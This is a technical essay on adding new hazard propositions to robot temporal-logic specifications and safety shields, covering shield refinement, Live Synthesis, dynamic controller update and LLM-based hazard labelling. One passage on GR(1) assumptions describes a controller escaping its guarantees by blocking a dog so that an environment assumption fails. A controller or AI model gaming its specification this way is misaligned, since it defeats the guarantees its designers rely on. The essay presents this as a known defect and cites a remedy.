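"Always p" needs no clause of its own because it is shorthand for "it is not the case that *true* until not p". Applying the clauses from the innermost part of a formula outwards proves the result for formulas of any length. "Always not *stairs*" is true of both runs above. "Always not *heater*" is false of the first and true of the second, which doesn't contradict the result because that formula contains the deleted symbol.

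The clause for "next" depends on how the robot's motion becomes a run. In one of the constructions that Tumova and colleagues describe, a new step begins only when the label changes, so a new proposition can add steps. Suppose *heater* means "within half a metre of the heater", and the robot comes that close while it is still on the ramp. The old run contained {*ramp*}, {*kitchen*}. The new one contains {*ramp*}, {*ramp*, *heater*}, {*kitchen*, *heater*}, and deleting *heater* leaves {*ramp*}, {*ramp*}, {*kitchen*}. The rule "always, if *ramp*, then next *kitchen*" was true and is now false, although the robot moved in exactly the same way. Repeating a set does not affect rules without "next". Engineers can avoid the problem by reading the labels at fixed time intervals, or once per place, as in the house.

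### Three conditions

A guarantee covers every run that the shield allows. If the new shield never permits an action that the old one would have blocked in the same situation, then deleting *heater* from any run under the new shield leaves a run that the old shield would also have allowed. By the old proof, that run obeys "always not *stairs*". The full run obeys the rule too, since the rule does not mention *heater*.

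This argument needs three things:

1. The old propositions keep their meaning, so the labelling function returns the same old symbols in the same states.
2. The model of the world still allows for every move the real system can make.
3. In every situation the robot can get into, the new shield permits at least one action, and only actions that the old shield permitted.

The words "at least one" are there because a robot with no permitted action still does something. On the ramp it goes on rolling.

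The shield that keeps the robot off the heater meets the third condition. From the doorway, the old shield permitted moving to the hall or the ramp, and the new one permits only the hall. Suppose the new rule is joined to the old one with "and", and the shield is recomputed on the same model. If the old shield was maximally permissive, the new one will always meet the third condition, because the old shield already permitted every action that a shield for both rules permits.

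The argument does not prove that the robot will avoid the heater, because the old shield satisfies all three conditions and sends the robot straight there. The new rule needs its own proof, from the new synthesis.

### Breaking the conditions one at a time

Suppose the owner labelled the heater *stairs* as a shortcut before the symbol *heater* existed. At the heater, the labelling function returned {*kitchen*, *stairs*}, so the rule "always not *stairs*" kept the robot away. After the extension, the function returns {*kitchen*, *heater*}. The old rule is unchanged and every run still obeys it, but it no longer covers the heater. If the new hazard rule bars the robot only while the heater is on, the robot may now lean against the heater when it is off, which it would have avoided before the extension.

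The same thing can happen by accident. A vision model retrained to recognise heaters might mistake an open floor hatch for one, since both can look like dark rectangles near the floor. The hatch would then lose the label *stairs*. Leaving the old detector unchanged and running a second one beside it is safer. If retraining is unavoidable, the engineer can run the old and new labelling functions on the same recorded images and compare their outputs for the old symbols.

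A spilled drink on the ramp breaks the second condition, because the robot may now slide to the top of the stairs and the old shield still lets it set off. Dathathri, Livingston and Murray point out in *Identifying and exploiting tolerance to unexpected jumps in synthesized strategies* that synthesized strategies rely on an accurate model of the dynamics, and that errors in the model appear as unexpected transitions. A monitor could watch for these, but in the house the first one may be the slide to the stairs. The engineer has to prove the old rule again on a corrected model.

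Removing moves can do as much harm as adding them. For example, if someone stacks boxes at the foot of the ramp, the only action the old shield permits there becomes impossible.

Some changes to the model are harmless, though. A new proposition may split the kitchen floor into a part near the heater and a part away from it. The coarser model was already correct about where the robot could go, so the old proof still holds. Fu, Dimitrova and Topcu (2014) refine their models this way in *Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis*, starting with a few predicates and adding more when the controller cannot win the game. Their abstraction is sound, meaning a controller that wins the coarse game also wins the real one.

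The third condition fails whenever the new shield permits something the old one prohibited. For example, Gundana and Kress-Gazit let users join a new requirement to the old one with "or", so the robot can satisfy the new one instead. A motion filter that runs after the shield can replace a permitted command with its own. If the filter's failure set leaves out the stairs, it may steer the robot there to avoid the heater. When a language model writes new rules for each situation, as in RoboGuard, an old rule stays in force only if the model writes it again.

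Sometimes the loosening is deliberate. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) adapt a specification after the environment has broken an assumption, weakening the guarantees as little as they can. They found adaptations that kept every original guarantee in their case studies, which is encouraging but doesn't establish the same for other cases. Each adapted specification also needs its own synthesis.

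A shield that fails the third condition may still be safe. If the old shield was stricter than its rule required, the new one may permit more actions and still enforce the rule, but this has to be proved directly.

### Finishing tasks and staying out of the way

The argument works for statements about every permitted run. If all the old runs avoid the stairs, so does any subset of them. The argument doesn't work for a statement that some permitted run reaches a goal, because the subset may leave that run out. Under the old shield, a sensible planner could fetch a cup from the kitchen whenever someone asked. With the heater there, the new shield still keeps the robot off the stairs but permits no run that reaches the kitchen.

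In the extreme case, a shield that forces a robot in the hall to stay there meets all three conditions. It keeps the robot off the stairs and the heater, but it also prevents the robot from doing anything useful from then on.

Minimal interference doesn't transfer to the new shield either. Corsi and colleagues define a minimally intervening shield relative to one model and one safety specification, so the property has to be shown again for each new specification. The old shield was minimally intervening for the rule about the stairs. The new one interferes more than that rule requires, because it turns the robot back at a doorway from which it could have reached the kitchen without going near the stairs.

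### Where the robot is at the handover

The rule "always not *heater*" needs a starting step. If it covered the robot's whole past, touching the heater once last week would make it permanently false. The usual convention is that a rule applies from the moment it comes into force. *Synthesis of Large Dynamic Concurrent Programs from Dynamic Specifications* (2008) follows this convention for programs that gain new specifications as they run.

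Even so, what the robot can promise depends on where it stands.

| Robot's place at the handover | "Always not *heater*" | What a shield can still guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Holds from this step | Both rules from now on |
| Doorway | Holds from this step, if the robot turns back | Both rules from now on |
| Ramp | No safe action exists | Never on the stairs, and off the heater from two steps later |
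| Kitchen floor | Already broken | Never on the stairs, and off the heater from the next step |

From the kitchen floor the robot can reach the hall in one step, so "next, always not *heater*" is realizable together with the old rule. From the ramp it needs two steps, and the first, into the kitchen, breaks the heater rule. It could go to the stair head instead, which would satisfy the heater rule but leave it stuck at the top of the stairs. Someone has to decide that briefly touching a hot grille is less bad than a possible fall, because that ranking can't be derived from the logic.

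When the robot is outside the new winning region, Corsi and colleagues' handover algorithm leaves the old shield in force. This gives the kitchen priority, but the old shield also lets the robot stay on the kitchen floor, so a planner with no other task could keep it beside the heater indefinitely. A temporary shield for the weaker rule in the table would force the robot to leave.

### Live Synthesis and unfinished obligations

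Unlike "always not *stairs*", some rules can leave the robot with an unfinished task when a new controller takes over. Suppose the robot must go to the kitchen at some point after every call from there, and someone has just called. A new controller that starts with no record of earlier events would ignore the call.

*Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) treats this as a synthesis problem of its own. The synthesis program receives the old specification, a new specification and information about what the running system has done. It must produce a replacement that satisfies the new specification and completes whatever the old system left unfinished. The new set of atomic propositions must contain the old one, so the method allows new propositions to be added. It produces whole controllers, but the same reasoning applies to a shield.

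The running example is a satellite orbiting Mars. Base stations on the surface send it measurements and wait for instructions, and the satellite relays reports to Earth when all the stations have sent data. When one station breaks down, the satellite would wait for it forever, so it needs a new controller. The engineers cannot just drop the broken station from the specification and restart, because another station may be waiting for an instruction, and the new controller would have no record that it must send it.

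The researchers define an extension of linear temporal logic called LiveLTL, which evaluates the two specifications differently:

- The new specification applies to the run from the update onwards.
- The old specification applies from the beginning and continues past the update, but its "always" parts count as satisfied once the update has happened.

The second rule follows from a decision about which obligations a new system inherits from the old one. It inherits those the old system had already incurred, provided they can be met in a finite number of steps, but the old system may not create new ones after it has been replaced.

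Suppose a robot follows the rule "always, if *call*, then eventually *kitchen*", and its specification is updated at step 5. If a call from step 3 is still unanswered, "eventually *kitchen*" passes to the new controller. A call at step 7 creates no obligation unless the new specification repeats the rule. If the new specification contains "always not *heater*" and the heater is on the kitchen floor, no controller can both answer the earlier call and obey the new rule. The synthesis program then reports that the update is unrealizable, so the engineers learn of the conflict before the handover.

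"Always" rules lapse when the system is updated, so the engineer has to restate any that should still hold. Suppose the robot is on the ramp and the update specification contains only "always not *heater*". Driving to the stair head is then a correct update, because "always not *stairs*" expired with the old system. If the new specification includes both rules, the update from the ramp is unrealizable, as it should be.

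Restating an old rule after an update is not always enough. Suppose the robot is already under the rule "after touching the heater, do not touch fabric until washed", and someone later adds a symbol for something else. A strong "until" requires that the robot eventually gets washed, while a weak one lets it go unwashed as long as it avoids fabric. The strong version carries over because it is an obligation that can be met in finitely many steps. A safety shield would use the weak version, which lapses under the LiveLTL definitions. The restated rule applies only from the update onwards, so a robot that touched the heater beforehand could brush against a curtain right after the update. The engineer would have to add "no fabric until washed" to the new specification by hand.

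The researchers track unmet obligations with an obligation monitor, a finite-state machine that runs beside the old system and whose states are the formulas still to be satisfied. In their example, a satellite has just received a measurement from each of two stations, so it must still send an instruction to both and a report to Earth. If only one station had sent a measurement in that step, the satellite would only have to send that station an instruction.

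A finite-trace update is correct after one particular history, while a universal update is correct after any history the old system could have produced. An operator can therefore install a universal update at any moment without checking the history. In the house, with both rules in the new specification, finite-trace updates exist after histories that end in the hall or the doorway, but no universal update exists because some histories end on the ramp. To find universal updates, the program solves a game in which the environment controls everything before the switch and can steer the old system into the situation that makes updating hardest. This problem is in the same worst-case complexity class as ordinary synthesis.

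Finkbeiner and colleagues tried 21 updates with a prototype. For each one, they counted the states of the obligation monitor, then checked how many of those states have an update and whether one update works for all of them. The table gives some of their results.

| Update | Monitor states | States with an update | Universal update | Seconds, new specification alone | Seconds, universal update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
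| Robot that visits each place once starts to patrol them | 6 | 6 | Yes | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Relay station gains a second base station | 4 | 4 | Yes | 16.26 | 17.23 |
| Relay station loses one of two | 19 | 19 | Yes | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Simple arbiter with two clients becomes a full one | 4 | 2 | No | 0.56 | – |
| Full arbiter gains a third client | 11 | 6 | No | 5.30 | – |
| Receiver in a communication protocol, size 2 to size 3 | 9 | 3 | No | 0.43 | – |

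Universal updates existed in 17 of the 21 cases, and requiring one added at most 16% to the synthesis time. The relay station case is the closest to adding new propositions, since the second base station adds its own symbols for measurements and instructions. The update works because the satellite can still meet all its obligations to the first station while serving both.

The arbiters, which share a resource among clients, fail because the old and new specifications can conflict at the moment of the update. The simple arbiter grants access in turn, while the full version may grant access only to a client that has requested it. When the update happens, the old arbiter may still be required to give a client a grant. The new specification counts only requests made after the update, so it forbids that grant as unrequested. The update is still possible from states in which no such grant is outstanding.

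All nine updates from the robot specifications succeeded, which the researchers attribute to a lack of conflict between the old and new requirements. Those updates change which places a robot visits, in what order and how often, or make it respond to an event. A hazard rule forbids the robot from entering certain places, so adding one may turn out more like the arbiter's updates.

### Rules about the past

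The full arbiter ran into trouble because the new specification didn't take an earlier request into account. The problem is worse for a rule about a new kind of object, because the old log doesn't even contain the symbol. The robot may have touched the heater an hour before anyone defined a proposition for it, and its log for that hour shows only {*kitchen*}. The new automaton's starting state must then be chosen without a record of whether the robot touched the heater.

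Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021), in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, work with drones that receive new missions in flight. Each of their propositions, called fluents, has a set of events that make it true, a set that make it false, and an explicit initial value. When one of their delivery drones gets a software module for a new type of package, its model starts in a state where the gripper holds no such package. This is certain to be correct, since the drone could not have picked one up before.

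Nobody can be certain of the correct starting value for *touched*. Starting it at false assumes that the robot never touched the heater, while starting it at true causes at most one unnecessary wash. For some other propositions, the cautious starting value is false. If a rule forbids the robot from moving the heater until someone has unplugged it, *unplugged* should start at false.

Old symbols can sometimes narrow the uncertainty. Suppose the new rule is "spend no more than ten minutes beside the heater", and the heater is in the kitchen. The robot cannot have been beside the heater for longer than it has been in the kitchen. If the log shows eight minutes of {*kitchen*}, the counter can start at eight, which leaves two minutes. If it shows twelve, the robot may already have broken the rule and should leave at once. An engineer who kept camera recordings could also run the new detector over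 them to fill in the missing symbol, though the detector may make mistakes.

### Letting the controller choose when to switch

In Live Synthesis, the update happens at a single moment chosen from outside the controller. In research on dynamic controller update, the new controller controls when the old rules end and the new ones begin. *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2020) describes a general technique for software that has to keep running, and Zudaire and colleagues extend it to robots whose missions include recurring goals.

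The operator's part is one event, the hot swap, which installs the new controller. After that, the controller triggers three events of its own:

- *stopOld* ends the old specification. Its safety rules hold until then.
- *startNew* begins the new specification, which holds from then on.
- *reconfig* changes the model of the world, including the available sensors and actions.

All three must happen eventually. The user may also supply a transition requirement, a formula that restricts behavior during the transition. The standard one is that *startNew* must come no later than *stopOld*, so that at least one of the two specifications is always in force.

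In the heater example, this gives the controller a strategy from every place in the house. In the hall or the doorway, it can trigger *startNew* immediately. From the kitchen floor it first drives the robot to the hall, and from the ramp it goes through the kitchen to the hall, obeying the old rule all the way. It cannot park beside the heater forever, as the old shield would allow, because the new specification must eventually start. This sets no deadline, but a transition requirement such as "after the hot swap, do not stay on the kitchen floor" would. The method cannot keep a robot on the ramp from reaching the heater, so it starts the new guarantee after the contact.

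Zudaire and colleagues give an example in which the delay does no harm. A drone is flying towards a depot with two packages when a new rule forbids it from carrying three. Under its new delivery routes, it would have to keep both and pick up a third. The controller delays the switch, drops the two packages under the old rules, picks up the third, and only then adopts the new mission.

Sometimes no overlap is possible. In another example, the old mission bans the drone from one side of an area and the new mission bans it from the other. Every location breaks one of the two rules, so the standard transition requirement has no solution. With no requirement, the controller could do anything between *stopOld* and *startNew*. A person can fix this by stating what may happen in the gap, for instance that the drone may cross only along the bottom edge.

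A version of this ran on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadcopter, over 163 locations of 10 by 10 metres. The first mission took 0.5 seconds to synthesize and the update took 7.4 seconds. The drone dropped the old mission while inside the new no-fly zone and began the new mission as it left. Across four scenarios, some of them simulated, synthesizing the update took 1.8 to 36.8 seconds, compared with half a second or less for the original mission.

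In one of the real flights, the operators in effect extended the drone's vocabulary. While it was patrolling at height, they uploaded an image-processing module that detects red objects and a proposition that is true when the module finds one. The new mission used that proposition in a low-altitude search. The operators had chosen the symbol and written the detector themselves, so the drone did not have to cope with an object it failed to recognise, but they did add the new symbol to its logic in flight, under a proven transition.

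The two approaches differ most in what they do when nobody specifies anything:

| | Live Synthesis | Dynamic controller update for missions with goals |
|---|---|---|
| Old "always" rules | Lapse at the update unless restated | Hold until the controller triggers *stopOld* |
| Unfinished tasks | Pass to the new controller | Lapse unless a transition requirement keeps them |
| Start of the new rules | At the update | When the controller triggers *startNew* |

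An engineer adding a hazard rule would want the old safety rules to hold throughout the change, even if that means delaying or abandoning unfinished tasks. *Dynamic Update for Synthesized GR(1) Controllers* (Amram, Maoz and colleagues, 2022) computes a separate bridge controller that takes the system from one GR(1) specification to the other. The paper proves the method sound and complete, so if it finds no safe transition, none exists under the paper's definition.

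### Objects that move by themselves

A heater stays where people put it, but a dog moves. If the new object is a dog, and the rule is "always not *dog*", where *dog* means that the robot and the dog are in the same place, the specification is unrealizable from every state. The environment controls the dog, and nothing in the specification stops it from moving the dog onto the robot. The specification must even state that a dog cannot be in two places at once. *INPROVF* (2025) gives a constraint of this kind, about objects in general, as an example of what the full specification includes but the user's statement of the task leaves out.

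Somebody therefore has to add an assumption, such as that the dog never walks into the place where the robot is. At each step the dog moves first and then the robot. Under this assumption, a robot in the hall is safe as long as it stays there. It is not safe on the ramp, because the dog may go and stand on the kitchen floor, or in the doorway, because the dog may slip into the hall behind it and leave it only the ramp. The shield would therefore keep a robot in the hall from leaving. A stronger assumption, that the dog stays where it is from the time the robot enters the doorway until it has left the ramp, would let the robot through whenever the dog is in the garden, but the robot's safety would then depend on the dog staying put.

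The way the engineer writes the assumption into the formula matters for the old guarantee. In GR(1), if the environment violates its assumptions, no restrictions on the controller apply, as *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) spells out. Consider two versions:

- "If the dog keeps to the assumption, then always not *stairs* and always not *dog*."
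- "Always not *stairs*, and if the dog keeps to the assumption, then always not *dog*."

In the first version, if the dog enters the wrong room, the robot is also released from the rule about the stairs, which previously didn't depend on the dog. The second version keeps the old guarantee outside the "if". A shield for the second version can permit only actions that the old shield permitted, so the robot always stays in the old winning region. If the dog breaks the assumption, the old shield can take over immediately and keep the robot off the stairs, though not necessarily away from the dog.

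A controller can also satisfy its specification by making an assumption fail. Suppose the engineer assumes that a dog lying in the way will eventually get up and leave. If the controller blocks the dog's only way out, the assumption fails and the robot no longer has to meet its guarantees. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (2024) treats this as a known defect in specifications and shows how to synthesize controllers that never prevent the environment from meeting its assumptions.

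The robot also has to detect where the dog is. Fu and colleagues' robot faces moving obstacles whose behaviour is known only to satisfy certain temporal-logic formulas, and in one of their sensor models it can observe an obstacle only within two units in each direction. A controller must choose the same action in any two situations it cannot tell apart. If no such controller exists, their procedure checks whether one would exist with complete information. If so, the predicates that controller needs indicate which sensors would be enough. For the house, under the stronger assumption about the dog, the missing predicate is whether the dog is already on the kitchen floor when the robot reaches the doorway. If the robot cannot see the kitchen from there, the shield has to keep it off the ramp.

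## Hazard labels from users and language models

The proof for the heater shield starts from the warning "That gets hot, keep away from it". The synthesis program cannot check whether the warning is true or whether the formula matches it. If either is wrong, the program still produces a shield with a valid proof. Santos and colleagues' system, which uses a filter in the motion controller, has the same weakness because it also takes its forbidden region from what somebody says.

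### Four parts of a hazard label

A hazard label must specify which object it refers to (the name), when the new proposition is true (the detector), what the robot must or must not do (the rule), and when and to whom the rule applies (the scope). Each part can be wrong in two directions.

| Part | Error that leaves the heater unguarded | Error that costs the robot its task |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The label goes to the umbrella stand in the hall | The name is "radiator", and every room has one on the wall |
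| Detector | It misses the heater when a towel hangs over it | It fires on a white bin |
| Rule | "Always, if *heater*, then eventually not *heater*" | "Always not *kitchen*", even after the heater has gone |
| Scope | Only while the switch is on, though the grille stays hot afterwards | At all times, though the heater has been unplugged since spring |

A wrong label can be worse than no label. If the person points at the heater but the vision model picks out the umbrella stand, the labelling function returns {*hall*, *heater*} for the hall. The new shield then permits only the ramp from the doorway, and only the kitchen floor, where the real heater is, from the ramp. With no label, the robot could have turned back to the hall. The name "radiator" can instead match too many places. If the hall and the kitchen both have one, the specification is unrealizable from every place, as it was with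 two heaters.

Detector errors add up over time. Suppose the robot looks into the kitchen from the doorway before each trip, labels the floor from that one look, and misses the heater one time in fifty. At ten trips a day, the chance of at least one miss within five days is 64%, and after a miss the robot is on the ramp and cannot turn back. Keeping the label until someone removes it would help, but the kitchen would then stay closed after the heater had moved. Which error is dangerous also depends on the rule. A miss is dangerous under "always not *heater*", but under "do not move the heater until *unplugged*" the danger is a false detection of *unplugged*, because the robot would then pull on a heater that is still plugged in.

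A rule can fail to match its own explanation. For each rule, RoboGuard's language model generates an explanation and a formula. In one example from Ravichandran and colleagues' RoboGuard paper, the explanation is that the robot must not block a doorway and so has to leave immediately. The formula requires only that, after going to the doorway, the robot eventually does something other than go to the doorway. "Eventually" sets no deadline. The propositions also stand for commands, not positions, so a robot that drives into the doorway and then waits there satisfies the formula. The heater rule in the table has the same flaw. It would let the robot lean on the grille for an hour, and a safety shield could not enforce it, because no finite run violates it.

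Scope errors often leave out someone or something that the rule should cover. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested language models on written requirements, one of which said that only the user who starts a call may talk and that others may only listen. The formulas often covered only the speaker or only the listeners. "Always not *heater*" has a similar gap, because it restricts where the robot is but not what it moves. On a map finer than the five places, the robot could push a laundry basket up against the grille without breaking the rule. A rule can also cover too small an area. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) gives the example of a wet floor sign, where the danger is the floor around the sign. A rule that only kept the robot from bumping into the sign would still let it move onto the wet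 floor.

### What robots have asked people

Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction*, built a robot that asks its user for missing assumptions. The user gives an instruction such as "Pick up the blue cube", a trained model turns it into a GR(1) specification, and a synthesis program looks for a controller. If the specification is unrealizable, the system goes on as follows:

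1. It adds what the robot currently perceives, such as which bins are open, and tries again.
2. If that fails, it extracts a counter-strategy, the moves by which the environment could make the robot fail.
3. It derives an assumption that would rule out those moves and puts it to the user as a yes-or-no question, for example "Will the blue block remain within reach?"
4. If the user says yes, it adds the assumption and synthesises again. It repeats this until it finds a controller or the user has rejected every question.

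The questions refer to objects on the table and require no knowledge of logic. The researchers used the system to sort and stack cubes with a Baxter, a two-armed research robot. Their model recovered the full meaning of 42 of the 60 instructions they had trained it on, and it would probably do worse on new ones.

For the heater, this method could supply part of the scope. If the rule is "keep off it while it is on", a robot in the hall that has to fetch a cup from the kitchen cannot guarantee success, because somebody might switch the heater on. The answer to "Will the heater stay off until I am back?" would settle it. But the robot asks only when synthesis fails, and a hazard that nobody has mentioned never makes synthesis fail, so without the heater rule the robot sets off without asking. The symbols also come from fixed lists, such as cubes, bins and grippers, so the robot could not ask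 about a heater until someone had added one.

Yang and colleagues' Safety Chip starts from prohibitions instead of tasks. In its tests, temporal-logic experts stated the constraints in English, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 translated them into formulas, and in one condition the experts then corrected the formulas. The results are of historical interest because the model is old, but they are a rare measurement of the effect of having someone check the translation. The first pair of columns is for rules about the order in which to enter rooms, and the second is for rules that also involve objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it.

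| How the planner received the rules | Rooms: tasks completed | Rooms: no violation | Objects: tasks completed | Objects: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In English, in its prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| As formulas, unchecked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| As formulas that experts had checked | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

In the room tests, unchecked formulas allowed violations in 16% of runs, and the robot completed about a fifth fewer tasks with them than with checked formulas. The 100% safety rate depends on both the check and the simulator, which gave the monitor the exact truth values of the propositions. The test therefore did not measure the effect of detector errors.

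When SafeGate, the system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, lacks a fact, such as what a bottle contains, the user can supply it and the analysis runs again. When its library has no template for a hazard, SafeGate also asks the user, but the command cannot go ahead until someone extends the library. A program then checks every predicate in the compiled rules against a fixed vocabulary, but an unknown predicate only produces a warning. A user could therefore write a template about *heater*, and the system could accept it even though nothing in the system defines that predicate.

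SafeGate tests its request for a new template only on a real robot, and reports only that the system did prompt the user. It does not report how often the system failed to prompt when it should have, or how good the users' templates were. When a condition fails while the robot is moving, the monitor halts execution, which assumes that the robot can stop and so does not help on the ramp.

### Whether a language model notices the hazard

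SafeGate asks for a template only if a language model has already listed the hazard. The model receives the command, a description of the scene, what the system knows about the user, and the robot's abilities. It checks twelve combinations of three levels of analysis (the task, the surroundings and the user) and four kinds of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential, where the result of an action is dangerous even if the action is not). Fixed rules then decide whether to authorise the command, refuse it or ask. If the model does not list the heater as a hazard, SafeGate does not ask for a template and the command goes through.

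The developers tested these stages on 230 written commands, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for the analysis. For comparison, they gave the same commands to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, with a single prompt.

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
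| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |

All three stopped every unsafe command, and SafeGate blocked far fewer safe ones. SafeGate's low rate in the last column is less reassuring. The paper presents it as selectiveness, since the system resolves some ambiguous commands by itself, but also says that the way SafeGate defers needs more work. For an unfamiliar object, asking too often is safer than asking too rarely. The developers also wrote both the commands and the first version of the template library, so the benchmark gives little evidence of how the system handles hazards they did not think of.

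Tests on pictures and videos of homes are less encouraging. *TSHA* (2026) evaluated 22 vision-language models on 64 types of household hazard, with several hazards in each image or video, and found substantial weaknesses in the models' ability to identify them. Many of the harder cases are combinations, such as a child alone near a dangerous object or clutter in front of an escape route, where a model can recognise each object and still miss the danger.

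*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models detect unsafe robot actions in household videos, drew its list of hazards from a survey by Gemini 3 Pro and from injury reports by about 100 US hospitals. A list from a language model alone would mostly contain hazards that language models already mention, and the hospital reports add rare ones.

No published test appears to measure how well a 2026 model recognises the hazard in a kind of household object absent from its training data. Such a test would be hard to build, because even an object that is new to the robot's vocabulary, such as a portable heater, is usually well covered in a large language model's training text. For most things that people bring into a house, the model can probably state the hazard once it has the right name. Failures are then more likely to come from giving the model the wrong name or from the model not checking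 the object at all.

In RoboGuard, the rules that the language model writes depend on the robot's map. In one test the map contained no person, so the model wrote no rule about people. Once the mapping software had detected a person, the model wrote a rule against driving to them. For the heater, the model would write the rule as soon as the map contained a node named "heater", with no need for a user. If the mapping software labeled the heater "box", the model would probably never write the rule. Ravichandran and colleagues state that a badly wrong map would lead to wrong specifications, and that their guarantee depends on the specifications matching what the designer means by safety.

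### Turning the label into a formula

Systems that translate natural language into temporal logic usually handle the proposition names separately from the logic. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) explains that this is because "always" and "until" mean the same in every field, while the definitions of the propositions vary greatly between applications.

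In the tests of *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), the most common error by general language models was using the wrong proposition names. Their formulas were often well formed, but the names did not match the given propositions or were invented by the model. GPT-4o produced a formula with the right meaning for 8.3% of the requirements, and for 14.7% when it had five worked examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, reached 15.4%, and the paper's proposed system reached 27.8%. The requirements had nested temporal structure, which makes them harder than "keep away from it", and newer models would probably score higher.

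When the vocabulary is fixed, a program can catch a name the language model invents by looking it up in the list of propositions. This check doesn't work while the vocabulary is being extended, because new names aren't on the list yet. If the model writes "always not *hot_appliance*" but the detector reports *heater*, the rule has no more effect than one without a detector. The engineer can prevent this by accepting a new symbol only with a detector that has already returned that symbol for the object in question.

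*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent translator, which uses a small classifier to answer questions with fixed options instead of generating text. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", two questions ask whether the instruction includes a place to visit and a place to avoid, and two more ask which places these are. A program then fills a ready-made formula with the answers, so every output is a valid formula. The classifier runs on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a credit card. On a new benchmark of instructions for a mine rover, it made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the same data. It also generalised to propositions absent from its training data.

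This is good evidence that a program on the robot can produce the rule for a new symbol, but it is not evidence about the rest of the label. A simple text rule turns "street 5" into *street_5* and would turn "heater" into *heater*, but nothing connects the new symbol to the camera. Schön and colleagues also point out that a valid formula can differ from what the user meant, and that a translator cannot produce a formula that its questions don't cover. If the questions don't cover conditions, the best possible translation of "keep away from it while it is on" is "always not *heater*", which is too strict but safe.

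In Rodríguez and Sánchez's *SafeTap*, a language model translates plain-language commands for a simulated four-legged robot into settings for gait, speed and direction, but it cannot change the safety rules. Engineers synthesise the shield beforehand from rules such as "never gallop on slippery ground", and the shield corrects any setting that would break them. A mistranslation can therefore make the robot move in a way the user didn't want, but the rules stay in force. However, the robot has no way to learn about a new hazard, such as a heater.

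### Rules that a language model collects over time

Some systems let a language model add rules as the robot gains experience. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) uses one model, o3-mini, to write temporal-logic rules for another, GPT-4.1, which chooses the actions. After a task has failed, o3-mini reads the record of the attempt and writes rules of the form "always, if this condition holds, then next do (or do not do) this action". One rule, for the computer game Minecraft, forbids crafting a wooden pickaxe when the player already has one. On a benchmark of 100 simulated household tasks, task completion rose from 47% to 72%. In Minecraft, the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%.

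The results show that a language model can write useful rules in temporal logic, but the rules in these tests mostly prevent mistakes and wasted effort. Three features of the system would be dangerous for a hazard rule:

- The critic learns from completed attempts, so the robot would touch the heater before a rule existed.
- If the acting model runs into the same rule too often, the system deletes the rule. A planner that kept trying to fetch a cup from the kitchen would eventually remove "always not *heater*".
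- If the rules together leave no action, the system falls back on a minimum of rules written by hand, and every learned rule lapses at that point.

In the household tests, the system automatically generated propositions from the simulator, such as whether an object was open, soaked or next to another object. According to Gokhale and colleagues, the most common cause of failure was that these propositions were not expressive enough. For example, each plate and box had its own symbol, so the critic had to deal with 24 possible arrangements to say that each of four boxes should contain at least one of four plates. The researchers did not have this problem in Minecraft, where they wrote the propositions by hand.

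Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, store safety rules as English sentences in a "constraint space". For each task, a small model selects the rules that apply to the scene, and GPT-5.5 plans the robot's actions. A vision-language model then inspects the plan. If the plan fails, the vision-language model rebuilds the list of applicable rules, including any missing from the constraint space, and GPT-5.5 plans again. After three failures, the robot calls a person. GPT-5.5 also reviews the vision-language model's corrections, and the system permanently stores any new rules from the corrections that pass.

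The researchers tested the parts separately on tabletop scenes:

- *Selection.* From 93 stored rules, the small model had to pick those that applied to 150 new combinations of task and scene. It found 37.5% of the applicable rules, and 40.2% of the rules it picked did apply. Its selection was exactly right in four cases.
- *Inspection.* On 390 samples from 30 new scenes, the best of three inspectors, a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, was right about whether a plan should pass in 97.7% of cases. It restored 98.1% of the missing rules, but its complete correction matched the expected one in only 67.1% of the failures that it had caught.
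- *Learning in sequence.* The system worked through 50 scenes in groups of ten and learned from each group before the next. People judged the final plan safe and complete in three, four, two, two and five scenes of the successive groups.

The 98.1% is the most hopeful figure for an object like the heater, although the new scenes may have contained familiar kinds of hazard. The selection result is a warning about stores that only grow. A rule stays in the store permanently, but it gives no protection in a scene if the selector leaves it out and the inspector doesn't notice. A shield enforces every rule all the time, and "always not *heater*" does no harm where there is no heater because its proposition is false there, so the detector, not a selector, determines when a rule applies. Wu and colleagues say that their framework does not replace formal verification, and they leave rules about time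 to future work.

### Asking a person to confirm the rule

The Safety Chip results are a strong argument for having a person check each formula, but the people in that test were experts in temporal logic. *STL* (2023) reports an experiment in which people, some with no training in formal methods, checked a system's behaviour under temporal-logic rules. It concludes that such specifications are not inherently easy to interpret and that experts overestimate how easy they are. The owner of a house robot is unlikely to spot the difference between "next" and "eventually".

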